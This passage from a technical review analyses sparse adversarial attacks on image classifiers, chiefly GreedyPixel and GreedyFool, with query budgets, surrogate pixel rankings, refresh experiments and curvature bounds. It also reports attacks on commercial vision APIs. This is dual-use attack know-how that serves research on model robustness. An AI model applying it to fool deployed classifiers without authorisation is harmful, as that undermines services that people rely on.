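### What one pass costs

Each pixel takes eight queries, so the number of queries in a pass through the list grows with the image's area. The usual limit of 20,000 queries is enough for 2,500 pixel visits.

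| Image size | Pixels | Queries for one pass | Reach of 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 8,192 | about 2.4 passes |
| 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 61% of the pixels |
| 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 401,408 | 5% of the pixels |

On CIFAR-10, the attack tests even pixels near the bottom of the list, usually more than once, but it leaves 95% of the pixels in a full-size ImageNet image untested.

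The query limit therefore matters much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a surrogate model's pixel ranking and a perturbation bound of 4/255, GreedyPixel fooled ResNet-50 on 60.0% of images with 20,000 queries, 89.2% with 50,000 and 98.1% with 100,000. At 400,000 queries, almost enough to visit every pixel once, it reached 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 92.6% of images with 5,000 queries and on all of them with 15,000.

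An attacker targeting a commercial service may be limited to far fewer queries. Wang and colleagues tested GreedyPixel on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition with 400 queries per image, enough to visit 50 pixels. They removed the size bound for these tests. The attack lowered the confidence score of the correct label, sometimes to zero.

### What the order is worth

To measure the value of the list, Wang and colleagues ran GreedyPixel with five different orderings and kept the rest of the attack the same. One ordering came from the target's own gradients, which amounts to having a perfect surrogate. Three came from different surrogates, and one was random. They attacked WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images from each dataset, the 4/255 bound and a limit of 20,000 queries.

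| Source of the order | CIFAR-10 average queries | ImageNet average queries | ImageNet success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own gradients | 1,510 | 7,826 | 86.1% |
| Best of three surrogates | 1,997 | 13,152 | 60.0% |
| Worst of three surrogates | 2,052 | 13,563 | 57.6% |
| Random | 2,220 | 14,149 | 54.9% |

Every run on CIFAR-10 succeeded on all the images, so the order affected only the number of queries. Compared with a random order, a surrogate's list saved 8% to 10% of the queries, and a list from the target's own gradients saved 32%. The attack visited an average of 278 pixels per image in random order, about 250 with the best surrogate, and 189 with the target's gradients.

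On ImageNet, the order also affected which images the attack succeeded on before it ran out of queries. The surrogates raised the success rate by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points over a random order, while the target's own gradients raised it by 31.2. With 1,000 images, the weakest surrogate's advantage is 27 images. A different random order might have narrowed that gap, and Wang and colleagues report only one figure for each ordering.

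The ImageNet query averages understate the differences between the orders. They appear to count each failed image as the full 20,000 queries, even though it would have needed more, and the random order had the most failures.

A good pixel order is valuable when the attack can reach only a small part of the image. On ImageNet, replacing the best surrogate with the target's own gradients raised success from 60.0% to 86.1%. Keeping the surrogate and multiplying the query limit by 2.5, to 50,000, gave 89.2%, so a perfect surrogate helped almost as much as the extra queries. The surrogates that Wang and colleagues tested achieved only 9% to 16% of the gain possible with a perfect one.

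With pixels visited in random order, GreedyPixel caused more than half of the images to be misclassified after visiting at most 5% of their pixels and changing each colour value by no more than 4/255. GFCS, another attack with access to both a surrogate and the target's scores, succeeded on 42.2% of ImageNet images under the same bound and query limit. GreedyPixel beat it even with a random order, so most of GreedyPixel's strength comes from testing candidates on the target.

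Wang and colleagues report no such comparison of orderings without the size bound, so these figures are weaker evidence about attacks with small pixel budgets.

### The case for the priority map

Wang and colleagues give three reasons for following the map: it covers the whole image, its order follows the steepest descent of the loss, and a surrogate's gradients can substitute for the target's.

#### Coverage

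The map lists every pixel exactly once, so a full pass tries each one as a way to lower the margin. Any permutation of the pixels, such as a random or left-to-right order, gives the same coverage. Coverage is therefore no reason to start with the pixels that have the steepest slopes.

It also requires enough queries for a full pass. CIFAR-10 meets this condition, and there the random order succeeded on every image. Wang and colleagues also attacked three CIFAR-10 models that had been trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust (adversarial training). They ran the attack for all 20,000 queries, enough to visit every pixel at least twice. The success rates were 16.5%, 14.0% and 21.4% with the targets' own gradients, and 16.4%, 14.0% and 21.3% with a surrogate's, so after that many queries a better starting order made almost no difference.

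On ImageNet, 20,000 queries let the attack visit only 5% of the pixels, and the argument doesn't determine which pixels those should be.

#### Steepest descent

If the attack can change one pixel by ε in each channel, the predicted fall in the margin is ε Σ_c |g_c|. The pixel at the top of the list has the largest predicted fall, so changing it should reduce the margin more than changing any other single pixel, provided the gradient comes from the target model and stays roughly constant over the change.

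After the attack changes the first pixel, the original gradient no longer matches the current image. Suppose pixels A, B and C start with slopes of size 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0. Changing A reduces B's slope to 1.0 because A and B affected the same feature. C now has the steepest slope, but B is still next on the fixed list. Greedy coordinate descent, the general method of taking the steepest step each time, computes a new gradient before every choice, whereas GreedyPixel without a refresh period computes the gradient only once.

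The argument therefore supports only the first step. If the slopes change slowly, the old ranking may remain useful for many steps, and the 32% saving with the target's own gradients suggests that it did help on CIFAR-10. But that is an experimental result about these models, and it doesn't follow from the argument, which would need the gradient to remain accurate for the roughly 190 visits that an average image took.

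GreedyPixel's acceptance rule limits the harm from an outdated list. If no colour at B is useful now, the attack wastes eight queries and moves on. If changing B still lowers the margin slightly, the attack keeps the change, even though changing C would have lowered it more.

#### Using a surrogate's gradients

The remaining argument is that a pixel with a steep slope on the surrogate is likely to have a steep slope on the target. This depends on how similar the two models' gradients are. Researchers usually measure that with cosine similarity. For a surrogate gradient g and a target gradient h, it is

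cos(g, h) = Σ_i g_i h_i / (√(Σ_i g_i²) × √(Σ_i h_i²)).

A value of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The measure does not depend on the length of either gradient.

Older work shows that this alignment matters. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that models with better-aligned gradients produced more similar adversarial perturbations. It treats alignment only as a relative guide, because an attack's effect also depends on the size of the target's gradients. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) tested a black-box attack that follows a surrogate's gradient and found that it needed fewer queries when that gradient had a higher cosine similarity to the target's. Surrogate gradients were also significantly closer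 to the target's than random directions were.

But the alignment can be very weak. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports an average cosine of 0.185 among a set of surrogates, but only 0.024 between the surrogates and models the attack had not used. A method designed to find weaknesses that the models share raised the second figure to 0.032. Two independent random directions across the 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 image typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero. On such an image, a cosine of 0.024 would be above chance, but the surrogate's gradient would still be far from a reliable substitute for the target's.

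GreedyPixel doesn't need the surrogate's gradients to align fully with the target's, because its map discards the signs of the slopes. The two models only need to have steep slopes at the same pixels. If a surrogate had exactly the target's slopes with every sign reversed, the cosine would be −1, but the map would still match the target's own. A low cosine doesn't prove that a map is useless, and comparing the map with a random order tests it more directly. In that comparison on CIFAR-10, surrogate maps saved 168 to 223 queries per image, while a map from the target's own gradients saved 710.

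Neither a larger surrogate nor one with an architecture similar to the target's helped. On CIFAR-10, the attack averaged 2,040 queries with RaWideResNet-70-16, compared with 1,997 and 2,052 with the two much smaller surrogates. On ImageNet, where the target was a ResNet-50, the ResNet-18 surrogate gave the lowest success rate of the three, although it was the only one from the target's family.

The choice of surrogates may partly explain the small gain. All six were adversarially trained, but the two targets were not. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared black-box attacks on ImageNet and found that adversarially trained surrogates worked better against adversarially trained targets, and ordinary surrogates against ordinary targets. On 1,000 images, the gradients of robust targets also aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even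 when the architectures and sizes were very different. Most of the attacks in the study transfer perturbations from the surrogate, and none of the results directly measure pixel rankings, but they suggest that GreedyPixel's main experiments used the less suitable kind of surrogate.

Wang and colleagues chose adversarially trained surrogates to make the changed pixels harder to notice. Such models tend to give high scores to edges and complex patterns, where a change is less visible than on a plain background. The benefit was small on ImageNet, where the best surrogate scored 0.0002 on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference (lower is better), and the random order scored 0.0004. On CIFAR-10, the random order scored slightly better than the surrogates, at 0.0001 compared with 0.0002.

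Wang and colleagues compared random orders instead of ordinary surrogates, reasoning that the perturbations of such models look like randomly distributed noise. But a map that looks random to a person can still match the target's gradients. If the findings of Djilani and colleagues carry over to rankings, an ordinary surrogate might have saved more queries than any of the six. An attacker would struggle to choose between the two kinds of surrogate in advance because, as *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) points out, nobody can measure gradient similarity directly when the target is unknown.

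## Recomputing the order during the attack

An attack can update an outdated ranking by computing new gradients at the modified image and sorting the pixels again. JSMA does this after changing each pair of pixels, and GreedyPixel can do it at regular intervals. Whether the update helps depends on how accurate the new ranking is and where in it the attack resumes.

### How an order goes stale

Take an image with three pixels, a, b and c, which all start at 0 and can rise to 1. The attack may change two of them (k = 2), and the margin is

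m = 1 − 0.5a − 0.4b − 0.1c − 2ac.

At the unmodified image, the slopes of a, b and c are −0.5, −0.4 and −0.1. All three pixels can increase by the same amount, so gradient magnitude and the add score both give the order a, b, c. The last term does not affect this order, because it adds −2a to the slope of c and a is 0 here.

An attack with a fixed list sets a to 1, which lowers the margin to 0.5. It then sets b to 1, which lowers the margin to 0.1. It has now used up its budget, and the model still classifies the image correctly.

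If the attack instead ranks the pixels again after changing a, the slope of c is now −0.1 − 2 = −2.1, while the slope of b is still −0.4, so the attack picks c. The margin falls to 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 − 2 = −1.6, and the attack succeeds with the same budget.

Testing each change before keeping it doesn't prevent this failure. GreedyPixel would keep the change to b because it lowers the margin from 0.5 to 0.1, but the test doesn't compare b with c, which would have lowered the margin much further. Without a pixel budget, the attack would reach c next and succeed with three pixels, so the stale order would only make it slower and less sparse.

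A ranking is also likely to stay accurate longer under a tight bound on the size of each change than in an attack that turns pixels from black to white. If a could rise by only 4/255, or about 0.016, the slope of c would move from −0.10 to −0.13, and b would stay ahead of c. It would take about ten such changes, each interacting with c as strongly as a does, to put c first.

Ranking again reveals interactions only with pixels that the attack has already changed. Move the interaction to b and c, so that the margin is

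m = 1 − 0.5a − 0.4b − 0.1c − 2bc.

Changing b and c together would lower the margin to −1.5. But the attack starts with a, which has the steepest slope, and changing a leaves the slopes of b and c at −0.4 and −0.1. The attack picks b next and fails with the margin at 0.1, just as it would with a fixed list. To find b and c, it would need to score pairs or be able to undo its change to a.

### How a refresh redirects queries

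GreedyPixel computes a new ranking after every N pixel visits, where N is the refresh period, and starts again from the top. The new ranking can move a pixel like c forward, but because the attack restarts each time, it never tests a pixel below position N in any ranking.

An attack on a linear model can stall if it returns to the top of the ranking after each refresh, because the model's slopes never change and each new ranking matches the previous one. Suppose the margin starts at 3.0, the top 100 pixels can lower it by 1.8, and the next 200 can lower it by another 1.5. Without a refresh, the attack tests all 300 pixels and lowers the margin to −0.3. With a refresh every N = 100 pixels, the margin reaches 1.2 after the first cycle and stays there, because every later cycle tests the same 100 pixels.

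On CIFAR-10, the 2,500 visits that 20,000 queries allow divide up as follows:

| Refresh period | Queries per cycle | Share of the image per cycle | Cycles in 2,500 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 9.8% | 25 |
| 300 | 2,400 | 29.3% | 8.3 |
| 500 | 4,000 | 48.8% | 5 |
| No refresh | 8,192 | 100% | 2.4 |

With N = 100, the number of different pixels the attack tests depends on how much successive lists overlap. If the top 100 never change, the attack tests each of them 25 times and never tests the other 924. If every new list starts with 100 pixels that the attack hasn't tested, it covers the whole image in 11 cycles.

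GreedyPixel's saliency score makes overlap more likely because gradient magnitude doesn't account for whether a pixel can still move in the useful direction. Suppose the slope of a pixel's red channel is +3 and the attack has already lowered red by the full 4/255 allowed. Red cannot go any lower, but the slope may still be steep, so the pixel can stay near the top of the next list and use another eight queries without improving the image. The add score avoids this because it ranks only pixels outside the support.

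The attack can also get stuck permanently. If it completes a cycle of N tests without keeping any change, the image is the same, so recomputing the ranking gives the same order. The attack then repeats the same N failed tests until it runs out of queries. With a fixed ranking, it would have moved on to position N + 1. Some later attacks avoid this by recomputing the ranking only after an accepted change, or by drawing a new selection of pixels when progress stalls.

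A refresh takes little computation. In the white-box setting, it takes three units, compared with 800 for the tests in a cycle of 100 pixels. The main drawback is that the attack no longer tests lower-ranked pixels.

### The refresh experiment

Wang and colleagues tested refresh periods of 100, 300 and 500 on CIFAR-10, using the undefended WideResNet-28-10 and the 4/255 bound. They ran each period with the target's gradients and with a surrogate's. For comparison, they ran an attack that ranks the pixels only once and cycles through the top 10%, 30% or 50%. These subsets contain about 102, 307 and 512 pixels, close to the three refresh periods. The table shows attack success rates.

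| Pixels per cycle | Target's gradients, frozen list | Target's gradients, refreshed list | Surrogate, frozen list | Surrogate, refreshed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 | 50.3% | 97.4% | 29.9% | 40.0% |
| About 300 | 90.3% | 99.7% | 86.1% | 91.6% |
| About 500 | 98.6% | 100% | 97.6% | 98.8% |

With no refresh and no restriction to the top of the list, the attack succeeded on every image with either source of gradients.

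With the target's own gradients, restricting the attack to the top 10% of pixels and making it return to the top of a frozen list reduced its success rate by 49.7 percentage points. Refreshing the list recovered 47.1 of those points. With the surrogate's gradients, the loss was 70.1 points, and refreshing the list recovered only 10.1.

Re-ranking helps less as the cycles get longer, partly because the frozen lists fail on fewer images to begin with. At about 500 pixels per cycle, it added 1.4 points with the target's gradients and 1.2 with the surrogate's. The first N visits are also the same with or without re-ranking, so it can affect only images not yet fooled by then. Since a surrogate's list fooled 92.6% of CIFAR-10 images within 625 visits, many of the successes at N = 500 probably came before the first re-ranking.

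The full list already succeeded on every image, so no refresh period could have beaten its success rate. The refresh experiment covers only CIFAR-10. ImageNet would be a fairer test, because the surrogate's list left 40% of images unsolved there. The results also omit query counts, so refreshing might have made some of the successful attacks faster without this being visible.

#### Why the surrogate gained less

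A surrogate's new ranking reflects how the attack's changes have affected the surrogate's slopes. In the three-pixel example, re-ranking worked because changing a made c's slope much steeper. If a and c interact in the target but not in the surrogate, the surrogate's new ranking still puts b ahead of c.

The surrogate's training may also contribute. Adversarially trained models like GreedyPixel's surrogates respond less to small changes in the input, so their rankings may have changed little between refreshes, which would have kept the attack on much the same pixels. The small gap between the frozen and refreshed lists at N = 100 fits this explanation, but testing it would require measuring how much successive lists overlap.

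Another possible cause is the query limit. The main black-box experiments allowed 20,000 queries per image, while the main white-box experiments had no limit. If the refresh experiment followed the same rules, the runs with the target's gradients could have continued for more than 25 cycles. That difference would affect comparisons between the target's gradients and the surrogate's, but not comparisons between frozen and refreshed lists that use the same gradients.

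#### When changes can be large

These results come from an attack that makes many tiny changes. When Wang and colleagues removed the size bound, GreedyPixel with a surrogate needed an average of 318 queries on CIFAR-10, or about 40 visits, so a typical attack would finish before the first refresh at N = 100. A sparse attack with large changes would need a much shorter refresh period, which the experiment didn't test.

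### Image quality

Wang and colleagues present refreshing the order as a way to make the changes less visible, in exchange for a lower success rate. They reason that it concentrates the attack on the most important pixels. They measured visibility with LPIPS, where lower is better, and SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images.

| Setting | Surrogate success | Surrogate LPIPS | Surrogate SSIM | White-box success | White-box LPIPS | White-box SSIM |
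|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refresh | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.995 | 100% | 0.0001 | 0.994 |
| N = 500 | 98.8% | 0.0002 | 0.996 | 100% | 0.0001 | 0.994 |
| N = 300 | 91.6% | 0.0001 | 0.996 | 99.7% | about 0 | 0.994 |
| N = 100 | 40.0% | about 0 | 0.998 | 97.4% | about 0 | 0.995 |
| Frozen top 10% | 29.9% | about 0 | 0.998 | 50.3% | about 0 | 0.997 |

Recomputing the order every 100 visits with a surrogate model's gradients raised SSIM by 0.003 but lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points. With the target model's own gradients, it raised SSIM by 0.001 and lowered the success rate by 2.6 points.

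The frozen top 10% matched or exceeded the image quality of the refreshed list, although its order never changed. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from changing fewer pixels. The selection of images may also contribute. If the averages include only successful attacks, those for runs with low success rates cover mostly easy images, which need fewer changes.

There was little room for improvement. Wang and colleagues showed ten participants 50 CIFAR-10 images attacked with a surrogate's ranking under the 4/255 bound, and the participants could not distinguish 47 of them from the originals.

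### Which image the new ranking uses

GreedyPixel's text describes updating the ranking at each refresh and returning to its first pixel, but the printed algorithm does neither. It recomputes the ranking from the original image, so the list would be the same every time. It also chooses the next pixel from the total number of visits so far, so it doesn't return to the top of the list. If the code followed the printed algorithm exactly, refreshing would have no effect.

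The results fit the text better. At N = 100, the success rate with a surrogate dropped from 100% to 40.0%, so refreshing had an effect. If the attack had returned to the top but ranked the original image again, it would have repeated a frozen list of 100 pixels. Its success rate with the target's gradients should then have been about 50%, as it was for the frozen list of 102 pixels, but it was 97.4%.

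The experiment most likely ranked the modified image and returned to the top of the list. Ranking it without returning to the top also fits the results poorly, because the attack would still have tested pixels at every depth, which makes a drop of 60 points hard to explain. The code that Wang and colleagues released could confirm this inference.

### GreedyFool: re-ranking while the support grows

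An older white-box attack re-ranks at every step without spending its next choice on a pixel that it has already selected. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, described an attack that adds pixels until the model makes a mistake and then removes the ones it doesn't need. Each step of the growing stage works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the margin at the current modified image.
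2. Multiply each pixel's gradient by a weight that is lower where a change would be easier to see, and set the result to zero for pixels already in the support.
3. Add the highest-scoring pixels to the support.
4. Use the new gradient to adjust every pixel in the support.

The last step lets the attack correct the colours of earlier pixels as it adds new ones. SparseFool, an earlier attack, treats the effects of pixels as additive and changes each selected pixel only once. Dong and colleagues also use the size of each slope, not just its sign, so pixels with steeper slopes change more.

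Using the latest gradient makes each choice the best one available at that step only to the extent that the gradient predicts the effect of a large change, and only after allowing for the visibility weights. Even the best choice at each step can lead to a poor set of pixels, as in the example where b and c interact but the attack starts with a.

The number of pixels added per step also matters. GreedyFool adds one at a time when the limit on how much each colour value can change is at least 128 out of 255. Under tighter limits, it adds one pixel in the first step, two in the second and so on, reaching 561 pixels after 33 steps. This is faster, but all the pixels added in the same step come from the same ranking. In the first three-pixel example, an attack that added two pixels at once would pick a and b, just as it would with a fixed list.

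#### The distortion map

The visibility weights come from a distortion map, which estimates how noticeable a change would be at each pixel. Dong and colleagues produced this map by training two neural networks against each other. A generator sets how much random noise each part of an image can receive, and a discriminator learns to distinguish the noisy images from real ones. The generator is also penalised for marking too many pixels as unsuitable for noise, so it learns to allow noise where the discriminator has difficulty detecting it.

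GreedyFool gives full weight to the 25% of pixels with the lowest distortion and no weight to the 30% with the highest, where changes are most visible. For the remaining pixels, the weight falls steadily as distortion rises. The distortion map depends on the original image, so the attack computes it only once. Only the gradient part of the score changes during the attack, so a pixel with zero weight can never enter the support, however large its gradient becomes.

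#### Removing unnecessary pixels

A pixel that helped early in the attack may become unnecessary after the attack perturbs others. GreedyFool's removal stage therefore starts with the pixel whose value has changed least and restores it to its original value. It then tries the remaining perturbation at strengths from 1 up to the size bound. If any of the resulting images still fools the model, the attack leaves the pixel at its original value and keeps the weakest perturbation that works. Otherwise, it reinstates the pixel's perturbation and marks the pixel as necessary. The stage ends when it has marked every remaining pixel or reached its iteration limit.

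With a size bound of 255, the attack must try all 255 strengths before it can mark a pixel as necessary. Confirming a support of 27 pixels therefore takes at least 27 × 255 = 6,885 evaluations. Dong and colleagues evaluate the strengths in batches, which makes this stage fast but doesn't reduce the number of queries a black-box attacker would have to make.

#### Results

The table shows the median number of pixels each attack changed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. All of these runs eventually succeeded on every image.

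| Dataset and size bound | GreedyFool | SparseFool | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 255 | 4 | 13 | 13 |
| ImageNet, up to 255 | 27 | 80.5 | Too slow to run |
| ImageNet, up to 10 | 222.5 | 615 | Too slow to run |

On CIFAR-10, JSMA changed more than three times as many pixels as GreedyFool, although both methods re-rank pixels during the attack. Re-ranking alone therefore doesn't explain GreedyFool's advantage. GreedyFool also uses a different saliency score, adjusts pixels it chose earlier and removes unnecessary ones. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

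GreedyFool had a smaller lead over PGD₀, a version of projected gradient descent that limits the number of changed pixels. With a budget of 50 pixels on ImageNet, GreedyFool fooled the model on 67.2% of images and PGD₀ on 61.1%. With 200 pixels, the figures were 94.6% and 92.6%. On CIFAR-10, PGD₀ did better at the smallest budget tested, with 15.2% against GreedyFool's 12.4%.

The difference was larger when the attack had to produce a particular wrong class. With 1,000 pixels on ImageNet (1.1% of the image), GreedyFool succeeded on 84.9% of images and PGD₀ on 64.2%. With 200 pixels, the success rates were 15.5% and 5.6%.

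### The Carlini-Wagner attack: starting from the whole image

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 sparse attack removes pixels instead of adding them. *AutoAdversary* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes each round as a full attack followed by a removal step. The attack limits the overall size of the perturbation, which lets it spread small changes over many pixels. The removal step uses the size of each change and the gradient to identify the least important pixels, then fixes them at their original values for the remaining rounds.

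Starting from the whole image can reveal combinations that GreedyFool's growing stage would miss. In the earlier example where b and c interact, we can assume for simplicity that the first round sets all three pixels to 1, which gives a margin of −2.0. The slopes of a, b and c are −0.5, −2.4 and −2.1, and each pixel has changed by 1, so a appears the least important. Removing it leaves b and c, with a margin of −1.5. Neither pixel would succeed alone, so the attack correctly stops with both.

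The Carlini-Wagner attack cannot bring back a pixel after removing it, so a ranking error in an early round is permanent. It is also slow because every round runs a new attack.

GreedyFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack are now mainly of historical interest. Neither is part of the later sparse-AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues criticise both attacks, along with JSMA, for choosing pixels with hand-crafted formulas and treating that choice as a separate step from the attack. Recomputing a ranking updates the gradients but not the formula, so a formula that wrongly ranks a certain kind of pixel, such as one with no room left to change, can do so every time. AutoAdversary instead trains a neural network to select the pixels while it optimises the perturbation.

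## Why a high-ranked pixel can have little effect

Even when an attack recomputes the ranking from the target's own gradients to account for pixels it has already changed, a useless pixel can come first. A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, but a sparse attack can move a pixel across its whole range, and the slope may change along the way.

### When the slope changes along the way

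Take two grey pixels, p and q, that both start at 0 and can rise to 1. The margin is

m = 1 − 2p + 2.5p² − 0.6q.

The starting slopes are −2 and −0.6, so p ranks first, with an add score of 2.0 to q's 0.6. This ranking is right for small changes. Raising p by 0.01 lowers the margin by 0.01975, close to the predicted 0.02, while raising q by 0.01 lowers it by only 0.006. But the slope of p flattens as p rises and turns positive at p = 0.4. Setting p to 1 raises the margin to 1.5, while setting q to 1 lowers it to 0.4.

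Refreshing the ranking doesn't help here, because rejecting the change to p leaves the image as it was.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) showed that the effect of setting one pixel to zero equals the pixel's value multiplied by the average slope between that value and zero. The same reasoning applies to any other change in a pixel's value. The slope of p goes from −2 at black to +3 at white and averages +0.5, so the margin rises by 0.5. The add score uses the starting slope, −2, instead of the average.

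An influential pixel can also have a small slope if the model's response is curved. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example that corresponds to the function 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1 the slope is only 0.034, yet reducing x to 0 changes the output by 0.993. At x = 0 the slope overstates the effect, because it is 5 but raising x to 1 changes the output by only about a fifth of that amount.

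### How large the error can be

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses the curvature of the margin to bound this error. For a given pixel, let λ be the most that its slopes can change per unit of colour change. The size of a colour change v is ‖v‖, the square root of the sum of the squared channel changes.

Let g(t) be the pixel's list of slopes after a fraction t of the move. The true change in the margin adds up the slopes over the whole move:

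Δm = ∫₀¹ g(t)·v dt,

where the dot means multiplying channel by channel and adding the results. The first-order prediction is g(0)·v, so the error is

Δm − g(0)·v = ∫₀¹ (g(t) − g(0))·v dt.

After a fraction t of the move, the pixel has travelled a distance of t‖v‖, so its slopes have changed by at most λt‖v‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two lists is never larger than the product of their lengths. Therefore

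|Δm − g(0)·v| ≤ ∫₀¹ λt‖v‖² dt = λ‖v‖²/2 ≤ λC/2,

where C is the number of colour channels. The last step holds because no channel can move by more than 1, so ‖v‖² is at most C.

In a colour image, C is 3 and the error can reach 1.5λ. The grey pixel p has C = 1 and λ = 5, so its error is at most 2.5. The predicted change of −2 and the actual change of +0.5 differ by exactly this amount, so no tighter bound can hold for every function with the same λ.

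If a pixel has add score Φ, changing it lowers the margin by somewhere between Φ − λC/2 and Φ + λC/2. A fall is guaranteed only if Φ is greater than λC/2. For two pixels i and j, the bound guarantees that i is better only if

Φ_i − Φ_j > (λ_i + λ_j)C/2.

Suppose colour pixel A has an add score of 2.0 and λ = 1, and B has an add score of 1.2 and λ = 0.2. The largest possible errors are 1.5 for A and 0.3 for B. A therefore lowers the margin by between 0.5 and 3.5, and B lowers it by between 0.9 and 1.5, so B could be the better choice. The scores differ by 0.8, but they would have to differ by more than 1.8, the sum of the two errors, to guarantee that A is better. If λ were only 0.3 for A, the required difference would be 0.75, and A would certainly be better.

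The prediction is much more reliable when the size of each change is tightly bounded. Reducing a channel's change from 1 to 4/255 divides the predicted effect by about 64 and the largest possible error by about 4,000, so that error becomes about 64 times smaller relative to the predicted effect. This is another reason why a ranking that works under the 4/255 bound may fail when an attack changes pixels completely.

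#### Networks with sharp corners

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Within certain regions of the input space, such a network is linear, so its curvature is zero. The slope can jump at the border between two regions, and no finite λ bounds the curvature at such a jump.

For example, suppose the margin has a slope of −2 as a pixel rises from 0 to 0.1 and is flat after that. The predicted fall from setting the pixel to 1 is 2.0, but the true fall is 0.2. Measuring the curvature at the starting image would not reveal the error, because the curvature there is zero.

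*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* acknowledges that ReLU networks satisfy the assumption only piecewise, and it doesn't estimate λ for any model. The bound therefore explains how a ranking can fail but doesn't predict how often it will.

Other work suggests that curvature is a problem in ordinary networks. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) cites findings that standard networks have excess curvature with respect to their inputs and that their gradients become more like random noise as depth increases. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) analyzes a single-layer model and shows that the stability of its gradients depends on the curvature of its activation function and the size of its weights. The paper proposes training smoother models instead of designing new saliency formulas.

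### How accurate the add score was during a search

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared predicted and true margin changes on 12 CIFAR-10 models and 5 ImageNet models. To test states that an attack would visit, the experiment ran a search that swapped pixels in and out of the support, choosing high-scoring ones somewhat more often, and stopped it before steps 100 and 1,000.

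At each stop, the experiment tested every pixel outside the support, one at a time, by setting it to the colour given by the add score. An ImageNet image with 50 pixels in the support had 50,126 such candidates. The experiment also removed each pixel in the support in turn. The results below are from before step 1,000 and cover, for each model, 64 images on which the search had not yet fooled it.

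A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same pixels. It is 1 if the orderings match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table also gives the ordinary correlation between predicted and true changes, which depends on their sizes.

| Models | Rank correlation of add score | Correlation of predicted and true changes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 undefended | 0.00 | −0.09 |
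| CIFAR-10, 9 robust | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 trained against sparse attacks | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.29 and −0.13 |
| ImageNet, 1 undefended | −0.17 | −0.21 |
| ImageNet, 4 robust | 0.06 to 0.12 | −0.05 to 0.04 |

If the two orderings are related as they would be for two normally distributed quantities, a rank correlation of 0.28 means that the higher-ranked of two random pixels is truly better about 59% of the time. With a correlation of 0.06, the figure is 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

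The add score was useless or misleading on both undefended models. It did best on the nine robust CIFAR-10 models, which were trained to resist size-bounded attacks. Such training may make the margin smoother, although it gave only a slight advantage on ImageNet.

These figures probably understate how well the score works early in an attack, because they leave out images on which the search had already fooled the model. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 models, gradient-guided swaps improved the image 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as random swaps before step 100, but only 2.1 to 4.6 times as often before step 1,000. Those ratios also reflect how colours and pixels to remove were chosen, so they don't isolate the effect of the add score.

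Some of the error may come from the colour rather than the position. The experiment tested each new pixel only in the recommended colour, which was usually not the best of the eight extremes. A pixel that raised the margin in that colour might have lowered it in another.

Interactions between pixels explain little of the failure at these states. On every model, the effect of swapping two pixels correlated at 0.95 to 1.00 with the sum of the separate effects of adding one and removing the other. The effects of single pixels were therefore nearly additive, but the gradient predicted each new pixel's effect poorly. The gradients came from the target model at the current image, so neither using a better surrogate nor recomputing the gradients more often would have fixed this.

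### Extreme scores at the top of the list

A correlation is computed over the whole pixel ranking, but a sparse attack uses only the top-ranked pixels. The table compares the mean predicted change in the margin with the mean true change on four robust models. A negative change helps the attack.

| Model | Top 0.1%, predicted | Top 0.1%, true | Low-ranked, predicted | Low-ranked, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
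| ImageNet ResNet-18 | −0.074 | +0.020 | about 0 | +0.003 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | −0.079 | +0.053 | −0.001 | +0.006 |
| CIFAR-10 PreAct ResNet-18 | −0.461 | −0.072 | −0.019 | +0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | −0.564 | −0.110 | −0.049 | −0.013 |

On the two ImageNet models, the highest-ranked pixels, which should have helped the attack most, raised the margin on average, and by more than the low-ranked ones did. The top 0.1% of an ImageNet image is about 50 pixels, so an attack that selected the 50 highest-ranked pixels would choose almost exactly this group.

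The problem extends beyond the first 50 pixels. On the ImageNet ResNet-18, the next 0.9% of pixels had a mean predicted change of −0.029 but a mean true change of +0.012. These are averages, so some pixels in each group may still have helped.

The results are better on CIFAR-10, where the top 0.1% is a single pixel. Changing that pixel lowered the margin on both models by only 16% to 20% of the predicted amount, but still by much more than changing a low-ranked pixel did. The ranking can therefore be useful even when the predicted effect sizes are badly wrong.

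The ImageNet predictions are so small that a little curvature can make them wrong. With three colour channels, a λ of 0.05 allows an error of 0.075, which is enough to cancel the predicted fall on the ResNet-18.

#### Heavy-tailed scores

The add scores on robust ImageNet models are heavy-tailed, meaning a few pixels have scores far above the rest. A common measure of heavy tails is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the scores after rescaling them to mean 0 and variance 1. The fourth power gives extreme values a very large weight. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

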